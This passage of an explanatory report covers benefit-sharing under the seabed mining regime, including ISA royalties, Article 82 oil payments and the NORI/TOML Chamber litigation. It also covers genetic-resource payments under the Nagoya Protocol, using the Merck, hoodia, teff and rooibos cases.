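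Greenpeace's role and the paper's support for a moratorium on mining are reasons for caution, but the revenue model and the sharing arrangement both come from work done for the Authority. The comparison with contractors is more misleading, because their 94 or 98 percent is revenue before the cost of ships, equipment and labor. Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge this and do not estimate profits. Raising the royalty to the 12 percent in the 1982 text would roughly double the long-term payments, but a rate that high would have to fit within the range for land-based mining.

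The payments could also be much smaller, because funding the Enterprise and assisting developing countries whose own mines lose business both have priority over general distribution. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the environmental group Oceans North told the Council in July 2026 that land-based producers could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, more than twice the royalties calculated above for all six mines. Not all of that loss would fall on developing countries with a claim to assistance, but even partial compensation could use up most of the royalties.

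### A fund instead of payments

Because the sums are so small, some members would prefer not to pay any of the money to governments. What is now called the Common Heritage Fund would instead spend it on ocean research, training and similar projects. The Finance Committee considered a draft proposal for the fund in 2023. In 2025 the Assembly asked the Authority's staff to develop the concept, and Cooper, an independent consultant, then wrote the framework for it.

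Cooper proposes two funding streams. One would use the formula to set a maximum amount for each eligible country, which would have to submit a qualifying project to receive any of it. Grants of up to $15,000 would help with applications, and the fund would aim to decide within 120 days. The other stream would pay for regional training and research centers.

A fund could keep small payments from disappearing into national budgets and make it harder for governments to misuse them. But under direct distribution, a government could in principle use the formula to demand a specific sum, while under Cooper's plan it could only ask for approval of a project. Gu (2026) warns in *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* that the fund could reduce the money available to the countries the convention meant to help. The Authority would also have an interest in the decision, since the fund would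 support the kind of research and training it already runs. Cooper wants a conflict-of-interest policy, a designated trustee and independent technical review in place before the fund opens.

The choice remains open. In July 2026 the Finance Committee discussed both direct and indirect distribution, and several countries objected that the fund had received attention at the expense of other options.

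### Approving a mine before sharing rules exist

No country has received a share of mining revenue, because the Authority has approved only exploration. Companies have paid application fees, which go toward administration, and have provided training places for people from developing countries. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported another delay to the mining rules in July.

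According to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that, even with finished mining rules, the Authority would breach the convention if it approved a mine without sharing rules. Under Article 140, the Authority "shall provide for" equitable sharing, and the Assembly must approve the rules for doing so. The Council can provisionally apply mining rules, but not sharing rules, while it waits for the Assembly's approval. Jaeckel and van Doorn add that without sharing rules, governments cannot judge whether a mine would benefit mankind as a whole. Gu also considers sharing rules a prerequisite.

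The main difficulty for this argument is the "two-year rule" in the 1994 Agreement. A state whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and can approve it provisionally based on the convention's general principles. Nauru invoked the rule in June 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. Most members say mining should not go ahead without finished rules, but the drafters evidently expected that approval might sometimes come before the rules were finished.

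Jaeckel and van Doorn probably go too far in saying that the Authority cannot approve any mine yet, because Article 140 requires a sharing mechanism but does not set a date for it. A narrower version of their argument, that the Authority must have sharing rules by the time there is money to share, is more convincing. Royalties start with commercial production, which could be years after approval, so the Authority might have time to write the rules after it approves a mine.

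Waiting would still be a bad choice for developing countries, because a company no longer needs their agreement once it has a contract. Before that they have real leverage, because the Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so one formal objection would block them, as Impakter's *You Can't Mine the Seabed Without Proper Rules* explains. Costa Rica, Brazil, Mexico and others called in July 2026 for sharing rules before mining begins. Their leverage would weaken if companies could mine without the Authority's permission. The Metals Company has applied to the US to do so and expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

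### Oil beyond 200 nautical miles

The convention's other payment rule still has its original percentages. Coastal states control the oil and minerals of their continental shelf, which sometimes extends more than 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from shore. Recognizing their rights to resources that far out made the Area smaller. In return, Article 82 requires coastal states to share part of what they produce there, but exempts developing countries that are net importers of the mineral.

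The state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year, it owes 1 percent of the value or volume of production. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth year, and it stays there. The first project likely to trigger payments is Bay du Nord, an oil field about 500 kilometers off Newfoundland.

The Norwegian company Equinor estimates that Bay du Nord has 550 million barrels of recoverable oil, according to CP24's *Final decision on Bay du Nord set for early 2027* (2026). Offshore Technology gives the planned capacity as up to 175,000 barrels a day. The table uses an assumed oil price of US$70 a barrel and compares producing at full capacity until the oil runs out with producing the same amount each year for 20 years. Real output would probably rise, peak and decline, so neither column is a forecast.

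| Year of production | Rate | Full capacity | Even production over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $45 million | $19 million |
| 7 | 2% | $89 million | $39 million |
| 8 | 3% | $134 million | $58 million |
| 9 | 4% | $109 million | $77 million |
| 10 | 5% | Field empty | $96 million |
| 11 | 6% | Field empty | $116 million |
| 12–20 | 7% | Field empty | $135 million a year |
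| Total | | $377 million | $1.6 billion |

The same oil at the same price produces more than four times as much money in the second case. At full capacity, 58 percent of the oil comes out during the five free years. A grace period measured in barrels instead of years would have removed this advantage for fast production.

Equinor has not yet decided whether to build the project. According to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Bay du Nord Project* (2026), a decision is expected in the first quarter of 2027 and the first oil in 2031, so the first payments would be for production in about 2036. Equinor has agreed to buy out its partner, BP, and would then own the whole project.

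Article 82 makes Canada responsible for the payments, and Canada can decide whether to recover the money from the company. In March 2026 the federal government agreed to cover the cost itself. Provincial officials said the cost could reach $1 billion, according to CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026). Danielle LaBrash of the International Institute for Sustainable Development called the decision a subsidy to an oil company and noted that the offshore regulator had warned bidders about the payments. Recipients are probably better off with a government as debtor, since Canada cannot dissolve itself or sell the oil field to escape the debt. But the decision means Canadian taxpayers would cover payments that Equinor's customers and shareholders might otherwise have funded.

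It is also unclear how the Authority would pass the money on. The Authority describes itself as a conduit to the convention's member states, especially the least developed and landlocked countries. Cooper would put the money in a separate account within the Common Heritage Fund, on the grounds that Article 82 requires payments "through the Authority" but not direct distribution. Gu finds this risky because money could go to the fund's research goals instead of to the countries that Article 82 specifically favors.

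### Unpaid dues

The Authority already collects money from its members, who must contribute to its budget. By mid-June 2026 it had received $7.3 million of that year's contributions and was still owed $3.5 million. The Finance Committee reported that 49 member states were at least two years behind and that six had paid nothing since joining the convention.

The old debts from 1998 to 2025 are small, totaling about $573,000. The six states that have never paid owe only $91,263 between them, and a member on the minimum rate, such as Kyrgyzstan, owes about $1,000 a year. Some governments may not bother with the paperwork. Regular reminders have failed to collect the money, and that matters more than the amount.

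A state loses its voting rights once it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years. The Assembly can make an exception if the state could not pay for reasons beyond its control, and in July the Council backed a procedure for requesting one. But only 85 member states sent representatives to that month's Assembly, so losing a vote would matter little to many of the others. The rule covers contributions to the Authority, and it is doubtful whether it would apply to a coastal state that withheld an Article 82 payment owed to other countries.

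## Deep seabed mining: who can sue, and mining outside the treaty

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created a dedicated court for seabed disputes, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is an 11-judge panel of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. States that join the convention accept the chamber's jurisdiction over mining in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No one sued there until 2026. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, brought the first two cases. The firm's American subsidiary is seeking US permission to mine outside the convention.

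### Who can bring a claim

Article 187 of the convention lists the disputes that the Chamber can hear. These are the main ones:

| Claimant | Defendant | Subject | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member state | Another member state | Breach of the seabed rules | A state helps a company mine without the Authority's permission |
| Member state | The Authority | Breach of the seabed rules, or misuse of power | The Authority collects royalties and never distributes them |
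| The Authority | Member state | Breach of the seabed rules | A state fails to supervise a miner it sponsors |
| The Authority or a contractor | The other party to the contract | The contract, or conduct that harms the other party | A miner withholds a royalty |
| Sponsored applicant | The Authority | Refusal of a contract | The Authority rejects a qualified company |

Environmental groups, fishing communities and individual citizens cannot sue on their own, so they need a government to sue for them. A company with an exploration contract can sue in its own name, because companies would hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars under contracts they could not enforce.

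A member state can sue in the Chamber for its share of the royalties, but Article 189 limits what the Chamber can decide. The Chamber cannot substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, and in a lawsuit it cannot rule on whether the Authority's regulations comply with the convention. Suppose the Authority adopts a sharing formula that gives Kiribati $20,000 a year but pays only $10,000. Kiribati can sue for the rest, but it cannot ask the Chamber to strike down the formula as unfair. The Assembly or the Council could request an advisory opinion on the formula, but Kiribati would first have to persuade other members.

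A claim that the Authority had failed to adopt any sharing rules would be stronger, because under Article 140 the Authority "shall provide for" equitable sharing. The Chamber could probably declare a breach, but it could not write the rules.

### Sponsoring states and the 2011 advisory opinion

A private company needs a member state to sponsor it before it can get a contract. Nauru (now Naoero) wanted to sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) but could not afford to pay for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's Council asked the Chamber in 2010 what sponsoring states are legally responsible for.

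In its February 2011 advisory opinion, the Chamber described a sponsor's main duty as due diligence. A sponsor must pass suitable laws and actively supervise the company, but it does not guarantee that the company will comply. It also has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach to environmental risks. Rich and poor sponsors must generally meet the same standard, because companies could otherwise set up in whichever country had the weakest rules.

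This approach can leave damage uncompensated. If a miner causes $200 million in damage and can pay only $50 million, a sponsor that met its own obligations owes none of the remaining $150 million. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses.

The judges then considered who could claim compensation for damage to the Area. They found no article that expressly allows the Authority to claim, but thought its power to act on behalf of mankind might imply a right to do so. They said each member state might also be entitled to claim, since duties to protect the environment of the high seas and the Area are owed to all. This is the closest the Chamber has come to saying who can sue for humankind, but the statement was cautious, the opinion was non-binding, and it addressed environmental damage rather than unpaid benefits.

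### Suing for interests that everyone shares

International courts have gradually accepted claims by states that have suffered no injury of their own. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia, because it found that the two countries had no legal right of their own at stake. Four years later, in a case about a bankrupt electricity company, the court said that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole.

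When Australia sued Japan in 2010 over whaling in the Southern Ocean, it relied on a shared interest and did not claim that Japan had harmed Australia in particular. In 2014 the court ordered Japan to revoke the whaling permits. Australia could not prevent Japan from then excluding disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, or from leaving the whaling convention in 2019.

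The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility go further by allowing any state to demand that another state breaching an obligation owed to everyone stop and compensate the obligation's beneficiaries. For the seabed, this could let one country sue for money that would go to others. The commission acknowledged that this part of its text went somewhat beyond existing law, so a court might not accept it.

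All these claims depend on a government willing to bring them. Humankind has no equivalent of the state attorneys general who can go to court to enforce an American charity's purpose. The Authority comes closest to filling that role, but a country that has not received its share may need to sue the Authority itself.

### The American route

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while states were still negotiating the convention. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the deep seabed. Under the Act, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas. Congress intended the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect for the United States, which has not happened.

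The 1980 law originally shared benefits through a tax of 0.75 percent of the value of the metals. It directed the proceeds to a trust fund, which could have paid what the United States owed under a future treaty. A mine producing $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $7.5 million, compared with at least $50 million under the simpler system in the 1982 convention. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything, because nobody had mined. A company that mines under the law today owes the Authority no royalty.

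For more than a decade, the convention looked like the better route to mining for The Metals Company and its predecessors. NORI signed an exploration contract with the Authority in July 2011. Nauru invoked the two-year rule in 2021 to help the company start mining, but the mining rules remained unfinished. In March 2025, near the end of a Council meeting, delegates learned that The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, planned to apply under the 1980 law instead. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law.

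President Donald Trump signed an executive order on April 24, 2025, telling officials to speed up licenses and permits for mining in international waters. The order also asked them to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, but did not require companies to pay into one. TMC USA applied within days.

The company needs an exploration license and a commercial recovery permit. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) announced in August that NOAA had published a combined application for both. By the end of September, NOAA had also certified an exploration application from TMC USA, a step toward a license. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that the center and a Hawaiian conservation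 group sued to challenge the certification, arguing that NOAA broke the 1980 law by withholding environmental studies and other documents the public needed in order to comment.

TMC USA was still waiting for a license and permit on November 9. Marine Technology News reported that The Metals Company's shares rose 13 percent that morning after the company said NOAA was expected to decide by mid-December. Other companies are taking the same route. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had passed an earlier stage of NOAA's review in June.

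### Overlap with the reserved areas

Mining applications made outside the convention cover about 80,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Austria, that are reserved for the Enterprise, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Enterprise is the Authority's mining arm. The reserved areas are one of the few benefits for developing countries that survived the 1994 Agreement, and unlike the royalties, they already exist.

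The Enterprise has the first claim to these areas under the convention, but it has no ships and almost no budget. It could still lose a great deal if an American company took the nodules. They grow only a few millimeters in a million years, so a later court victory could bring compensation but could not restore the site. At the July 2026 Council meeting, the African Group, China and Russia were among those that raised concerns about the overlap.

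### Whether the convention can reach an outsider

Neither the Authority nor a member state can sue the United States in the Chamber, because the United States never joined the convention. They also cannot sue TMC USA there as long as it has no contract with the Authority and no sponsor among the member states. Suing the United States in the International Court of Justice would also be difficult, because it withdrew its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

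Critics of the American route argue that the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary international law, which can bind states that never signed the treaty. The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Almost universal support for the common heritage principle helps the critics, but the United States can point to its consistent objections and its own 1980 law. Even if the critics are right about appropriation, it would be much harder to argue that custom also includes a royalty rate or a duty to pay the Authority.

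The Authority's secretariat proposed asking the Chamber for a new advisory opinion on these issues. Its draft questions covered whether non-appropriation is customary law and whether members must refuse to recognize rights to minerals that others take from the Area. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many states liked the idea in principle when the Assembly discussed it in July 2026. Australia objected that nobody had considered whether an opinion was necessary, and Singapore said the draft had arrived too late for states to refine the questions. China wanted to ask directly whether a state outside the convention breaks the law by acting alone. The Assembly could not agree, so Malta will coordinate work on possible questions before the next session in July 2027.

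### The inquiry into NORI and TOML

The Metals Company wholly owns TMC USA, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). The Authority has more power over NORI and TOML than over TMC USA because they hold exploration contracts with it. Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that TMC USA's application areas overlap substantially with the areas covered by those contracts. If NORI and TOML helped TMC USA apply to mine that seabed under American law, they may have breached their contracts.

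In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors, and all replied that they had nothing to report. NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful. The Legal and Technical Commission, the expert body that monitors contractors, nevertheless singled out two companies for further questions.

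ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) sets out what the Commission asked NORI in March:

1. Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might contribute to appropriating the Area or its resources outside the convention?
2. Had it acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights under the contract?
3. Had it shared exploration data with anyone outside the contract, or did it plan to?

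Greenpeace argues that the last question is already answered, because only the company's subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, had the right to explore the area, and their data informed TMC USA's application. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the companies shared data. Whether sharing it was a breach depends on the contracts and on what the subsidiaries did.

NORI did not answer the questions by the May 31 deadline. It asked the Commission to explain the legal basis and procedure first, and the chair replied that the Commission was not in session and could only decide collectively. NORI and TOML then sued, arguing that the Authority had identified them as possible rule-breakers without giving them notice, its reasons or a chance to respond. The Authority replied that it had only asked questions and that no one had yet found anything against them.

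The lawsuit briefly put NORI's contract at risk. It was due to expire on July 22, and NORI had applied for a five-year extension. In late June the Chamber's president told both sides not to undermine any order the judges might make, and the Authority responded by suspending its review of the extension. NORI asked the Chamber to clarify that the review could continue, but the Commission resumed it before the judges had to decide.

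### The orders of July 18

The Chamber decided only what should happen until a final judgment, not whether the Authority had violated the companies' rights. It gave the companies much less than they wanted.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| NORI and TOML: suspend the inquiry | Refused |
| NORI and TOML: block any findings or recommendations | Refused |
| NORI: bar the inquiry from harming its extension application | Replaced by an order to follow due process in both procedures |
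| The Authority: reject all the companies' requests | Refused |
| The Authority: make the companies pay its costs | Refused; each side pays its own |

The judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give the companies enough information about the procedure and the questions for them to respond meaningfully. Both sides had to cooperate, avoid making the dispute worse and report on compliance by August 31. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Provisional Measures Orders prescribed by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026), TOML's order was the same except that it did not cover a contract extension.

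The decision on jurisdiction could matter for much longer. The Authority argued that Article 189 denied the Chamber jurisdiction because choosing whom to investigate is discretionary. The Chamber agreed that it could not evaluate a contractor's compliance in the Authority's place. But it found that due process is a legal requirement and therefore "extraneous" to discretion, so it could review whether the Authority had respected due process. This finding is provisional, and the judges could reach a different conclusion at the next stage.

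The same reasoning might one day help a country waiting for its royalties. If Article 189 does not protect the Authority when it ignores a mandatory procedure, it should not protect a refusal to adopt the sharing rules that Article 140 requires. The Authority could still choose among reasonable formulas.

In a passage of the order less favorable to the companies, the Chamber wrote that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title to the resources of the Area" and has only the rights that the convention, the Authority's rules and its contract give it. NORI could hardly rely on its contract to justify mining under a different legal system. It is more likely to argue that TMC USA is a separate company. According to Antsygina, Judge Kittichaisaree suggested in a separate declaration that the Chamber could consider in its final judgment whether the companies were misusing that separation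 to evade the convention.

### What followed

On July 20 the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Several states, including France and Germany, said that their approval did not limit what the Authority could do if the inquiry found a breach. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record of good faith to count in decisions on future extensions. TOML's contract expires on January 11, 2027, so it will need an extension too.

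The Council also told the Commission to give NORI and TOML the information they need by the end of the Authority's 2027 session. The Commission could act sooner, but the deadline is more than a year after the companies first received the questions. NOAA could therefore approve TMC USA's application before NORI and TOML have to say whether they helped with it.

Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the lawsuits a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American applications. Antsygina thinks this is partly true, because the suits use up the Authority's time and support the company's story of unfair treatment. But the unanimous orders suggest that the procedural complaint was serious. The company could have a good legal argument and also benefit from the delay.

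### Why no beneficiary has sued

The Chamber's first adversarial cases were about the rights of mining companies. No state has sued there to protect the benefits promised to humankind, partly because there are no mining royalties to recover yet. The absence of payment claims therefore doesn't prove that they would fail. But a state could already sue another member for helping a company mine outside the convention, or argue that the Authority has taken too long to adopt sharing rules.

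Countries have little incentive to sue. NORI stood to lose a contract over a large mineral deposit, so a lawsuit was worth the expense. By the estimates in the previous section, an average African country would receive about $15,000 a year in the early period if one mine were operating. A hearing in Hamburg with several lawyers would almost certainly cost more than that, and the other members would get most of the gains from a successful claim. Countries could share the cost by suing together, but they would still need to agree on a case, and many would have diplomatic reasons to avoid confronting the United States or a sponsoring state.

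This difference would remain even if the judges treated both sides fairly. A contractor has a lot at stake and can decide alone to defend it. The beneficiaries are a very large group, each with little at stake, and they need governments to act for them.

### Due process and the remaining sanctions

The orders may eventually make it easier to punish NORI and TOML. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, argues that fair procedures make the Authority's decisions more legitimate and that the Chamber left its supervisory role intact. Fixing the inquiry's procedure now would also remove an easy ground for challenging a penalty in court. Under Annex III of the convention, the Authority generally cannot impose a fine or end a contract until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to make such a challenge.

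If the inquiry finds a breach, the Authority has several options:

- It can continue to name the company publicly as a contractor that needs attention.
- It can impose a fine in proportion to the seriousness of the violation.
- It can suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and willful violations, provided that it has warned the company first.
- It can take away the priority that an explorer normally has when it applies to mine the same area, if its performance has been unsatisfactory.
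- It can refuse another extension.

These sanctions would be powerful against a company that wanted to mine under the convention. They would be much weaker if TMC USA gets an American permit, because NORI's contract would then be a backup. Ending the contract would still do The Metals Company some harm, since the Authority could offer the same seabed to a competitor, and an American license would not bind miners from most other countries. But the Authority cannot fine TMC USA or collect a royalty from it.

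Member states have more influence over the ships, processing plants and customers that a miner needs. Article 137 forbids them to recognize rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the convention. Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, a member state, supplied the ship for NORI's mining test in 2022. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organizations, wants members to stop their citizens and companies from taking part in mining outside the convention and has suggested a blacklist of companies that do. If enough members closed their ports and markets to the metals, this would affect TMC USA even though it has no contract with the Authority.

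## Genetic resources: paying the country of origin by contract

Countries with valuable plants and microbes have an advantage over the International Seabed Authority. Collectors usually have to enter their territory, so governments can set conditions on access. The Convention on Biological Diversity and its 2010 supplement, the Nagoya Protocol, rely on this power. Governments have reported receiving about $53 million under the two treaties since 2014, roughly two-thirds of it in India.

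### Consent, contracts and certificates

The Convention on Biological Diversity rests on national sovereignty, not common heritage, although its preamble, reproduced by InforMEA, calls the conservation of biodiversity "a common concern of humankind". Article 15 requires governments to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. If a company develops a medicine from a plant it collected in Madagascar, Madagascar may have a claim, but Mali does not. If the same plant also grows in Mozambique, the company can go to whichever country offers better terms. Samples that botanical gardens and laboratories collected before the convention took effect in 1993 are largely outside the system.

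The Nagoya Protocol took effect in October 2014 and had 142 members by March 2026. The United States has joined neither the protocol nor the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Article 6 of *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* (CBD) keeps the convention's requirement of prior informed consent but lets a country waive it. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) found that 74 countries require consent in at least some cases and 21 have waived it.

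The user and the provider then negotiate "mutually agreed terms", a contract that covers the permitted uses and the benefits. The protocol does not set a royalty rate. The permit becomes an internationally recognized certificate of compliance when the country posts it to the treaty's online registry. Under Article 17, the certificate is evidence that the user obtained consent and agreed terms, but not that the user later paid.

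Members are also supposed to set up checkpoints, offices that collect information from people using genetic resources within their borders. A checkpoint can be a patent office, a research agency or a customs post. It can send this information to the providing country in a notice called a checkpoint communiqué.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 511/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires users of genetic resources to exercise due diligence to ensure that the material was legally obtained and that they share benefits on agreed terms. Its chapter on *User Compliance* lists the documents they need, including any permits and contracts. Users who cannot resolve doubts about legality must obtain a permit and agree on terms, or stop using the material. Users file declarations when they receive research funding and again at the final stage of developing a product.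 Each EU country sets its own penalties, and Germany allows fines of up to €50,000.

These rules mainly cover illegal access. A company with a valid permit that withholds a royalty has broken a contract, and the provider would normally have to sue or go to arbitration. Palau gives its own courts exclusive jurisdiction over such disputes unless the parties choose arbitration there, but a judgment from Palau is of little use if the company's assets are abroad and foreign courts will not enforce it. Malawi's model contract provides for negotiation, then mediation, then binding arbitration, with a default location if the parties cannot agree on one. Few countries have any experience with these disputes.

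### One plant from collection to payment

Suppose a German cosmetics company wants to study an Ethiopian shrub and accepts the terms Ethiopia reported for one real agreement: $50,000 upfront, $2,000 a year and 3.5 percent of net profits.

1. The company obtains consent, signs the contract, pays the $50,000 and collects the plant. If a visitor had taken seeds home without asking, there would be no record to follow.
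2. Ethiopia posts the permit to the registry. Many countries skip this step: 64 have issued permits, but only 34 have published any certificates.
3. The company spends eight years on research and pays $16,000 in annual fees. It may send extracts to other laboratories, and Ethiopia can lose track of them if the contract does not bind the recipients. A laboratory can also avoid needing the plant at all by downloading its gene sequence from a free online database.
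4. Before launching a product, the company files a declaration in Germany, and the German authorities can notify Ethiopia. If the company had developed the product in one of the 77 member countries without a checkpoint, probably no one would have asked about the plant.
5. The product earns a net profit of $2 million a year, so the company owes Ethiopia $70,000 a year. Ethiopia depends on the company's accounts for this figure. If the company assigned another $2 million of marketing costs to the product, the royalty would fall to zero.
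6. Ethiopian law gives the local community its share and puts the rest into a fund for conservation and community projects.

Ethiopia would have received $66,000 before the product reached the market. The much larger sums people hope for depend on the last three steps, when the plant is in another country and the provider has the least control.

### Merck, hoodia and teff

The most famous of these contracts predates the convention. In 1991 the drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private nonprofit, about $1 million over two years for up to 10,000 samples from plants, insects and microbes. Merck also supplied laboratory equipment and promised a royalty, at an undisclosed rate, on any drug that resulted. INBio committed 10 percent of the initial payment and half of any royalties to conservation in the country's protected areas.

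Merck renewed the agreement during the 1990s but never owed a royalty, because no drug reached the market. INBio later ran into financial trouble, and Costa Rica's National Museum took over its collections in 2015. The contract had paid for research and training, but it could not support INBio for decades. Costa Rica told the CBD Secretariat that its pharmaceutical agreements of the 1990s had not produced significant benefits. The country now works more with makers of cosmetics, plant medicines and supplements, whose products reach the market sooner.

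The San peoples of southern Africa have long chewed hoodia, a succulent plant, to suppress hunger. In the 1990s South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without consulting the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in Pfizer. After public criticism and negotiations with the San, the CSIR agreed in March 2003 to give them 8 percent of the milestone payments it received and 6 percent of its royalties.

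Pfizer left the project that year. Unilever later took its place, then abandoned hoodia in 2008 because of doubts about its safety and effectiveness. The San received less than $100,000 from milestone payments and no royalties. Even a successful product might have earned them little, because they were due 6% of the CSIR's royalties rather than a share of Unilever's earnings. Other companies sold hoodia pills outside the agreement.

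Ethiopia's teff agreement did involve a product that people were already buying. Teff, a gluten-free grain, is a staple food in Ethiopia. In 2005 a Dutch company, Health and Performance Food International (HPFI), gained access to Ethiopian varieties by promising royalties, license fees and at least €20,000 a year for a fund for Ethiopian farmers. The company paid only about €4,000 in total before it went bankrupt in 2009.

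Companies linked to HPFI's former managers continued the teff business, but they had not signed the agreement, so Ethiopia had no practical way to collect from them. One of them, Ancientgrain, held a Dutch patent on processing teff flour and sued a competitor, Bakels, for infringing it. In late 2018 a court in The Hague declared the patent invalid for lack of an inventive step. The ruling made it easier for others to sell teff products in the Netherlands, but it brought Ethiopia no money. Ethiopia would have benefited more from a clause binding any company that took over the patent or the business, or from a bank's payment guarantee.

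### Why rooibos kept paying

Rooibos, a South African herbal tea, had been sold commercially for about a century before the industry agreed, in March 2019, to pay for the traditional knowledge behind it. The South African San Council claimed a share in 2010, and the National Khoisan Council later joined the claim. According to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*, the industry negotiated because it feared that the government would otherwise refuse it a license to operate.

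The agreement sets a levy of 1.5 percent on the price that processors pay farmers for harvested rooibos. Ten processors pay the levy, according to the South African government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*. The first year's levy came to just over 12.2 million rand, which implies that the processors had bought about 820 million rand of tea. The government split the money equally between a San trust and a Khoi trust. The levy now raises about $700,000 a year, according to *SA’s small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025).

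Several features made this agreement easier to enforce than the hoodia or teff agreements. The tea was already selling, so nobody had to wait for a discovery. Only ten companies had to be billed, and the purchase price is much harder to manipulate than net profit. The companies also operate in South Africa, where the government can withhold their licenses. A country would have much less leverage over a foreign company that already has the country's plants.

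The distribution of the money is more controversial. Wynberg and colleagues report that small-scale farmers receive only 5 percent of the benefits, or about $35,000 a year, although they must also contribute to the levy. Many of them have deep historical connections to the plant but took no part in the negotiations. The final agreement included them only through the National Khoisan Council, whose authority some do not recognize. Wynberg and colleagues also point out that Indigenous farmers control less than 7 percent of rooibos land. A 1.5 percent levy could not change that, and collecting it reliably does not settle who should receive the money.

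### How much governments have received

The first full set of national reports under the Nagoya Protocol arrived in time for a review in 2026. The CBD Secretariat estimated that 23 countries had received about $53 million. It used the midpoint between high and low readings of the reports because countries had used different periods, currencies and methods. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers who advise companies on these rules, counted about $54 million in a slightly larger set of reports. Five countries received about 92 percent of it:

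| Country | Reported receipts | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 years | Over $4 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 years | $80,000 |

The two totals are close, but both rely on what governments chose to report. South Korea withholds amounts to protect trade secrets, and South Africa leaves out payments made directly to people who harvest plants. Brazil's figure covers many years before the protocol existed. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found 65 countries with access laws, but only 22 of them reported receiving any money. The receipts average $96,000 a year per country across all 65.

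Much of this money probably came from users within the country of origin, so the totals overstate how much foreign companies have paid. India granted 12,830 approvals between November 2017 and December 2025, according to Down To Earth, and more than half came from state and territorial bodies, which deal mainly with Indian users. Processors in South Africa pay the rooibos levy.

Countries reported issuing about 24,253 permits, so the $53 million averages about $2,200 per permit. That average means little because most permits are for non-commercial research and some are ordinary export permits. There is no reliable count of commercial contracts, partly because some countries treat the contract as the permit. Twenty-two countries reported access fees and upfront payments, the most common kind of monetary benefit, while only 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or license fees.

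Some of the money has helped. An Ethiopian project based on East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and funded the electricity for a village's water supply. But governments rarely track how much reaches conservation. Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, or about 16 percent of the country's reported receipts.

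### Two fines and twelve letters

Enforcement in user countries has been light. Nineteen countries reported dealing with cases in which users had broken the rules. Germany has imposed two fines, and in its other cases users who lacked documents were able to obtain them afterwards. The United Kingdom has sent 12 advisory letters.

This could mean that most users comply, but the checkpoints have done too little checking to show it. Only 65 of the protocol's 142 members have a checkpoint, and checkpoints in only 33 countries received any information from users. The registry holds 6,269 certificates and 371 checkpoint communiqués. These figures show that providing countries seldom receive official notice of what happened to their material. They do not give the share of permits that led to a check, since one sample can pass through several projects and many never lead to a product.

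Providing countries also sometimes failed to reply when German officials asked whether their laws applied to a particular sample. Germany then had to drop the proceedings, even though a violation may have occurred. A larger fine would not have helped, because the authorities could not establish which rules the user had broken.

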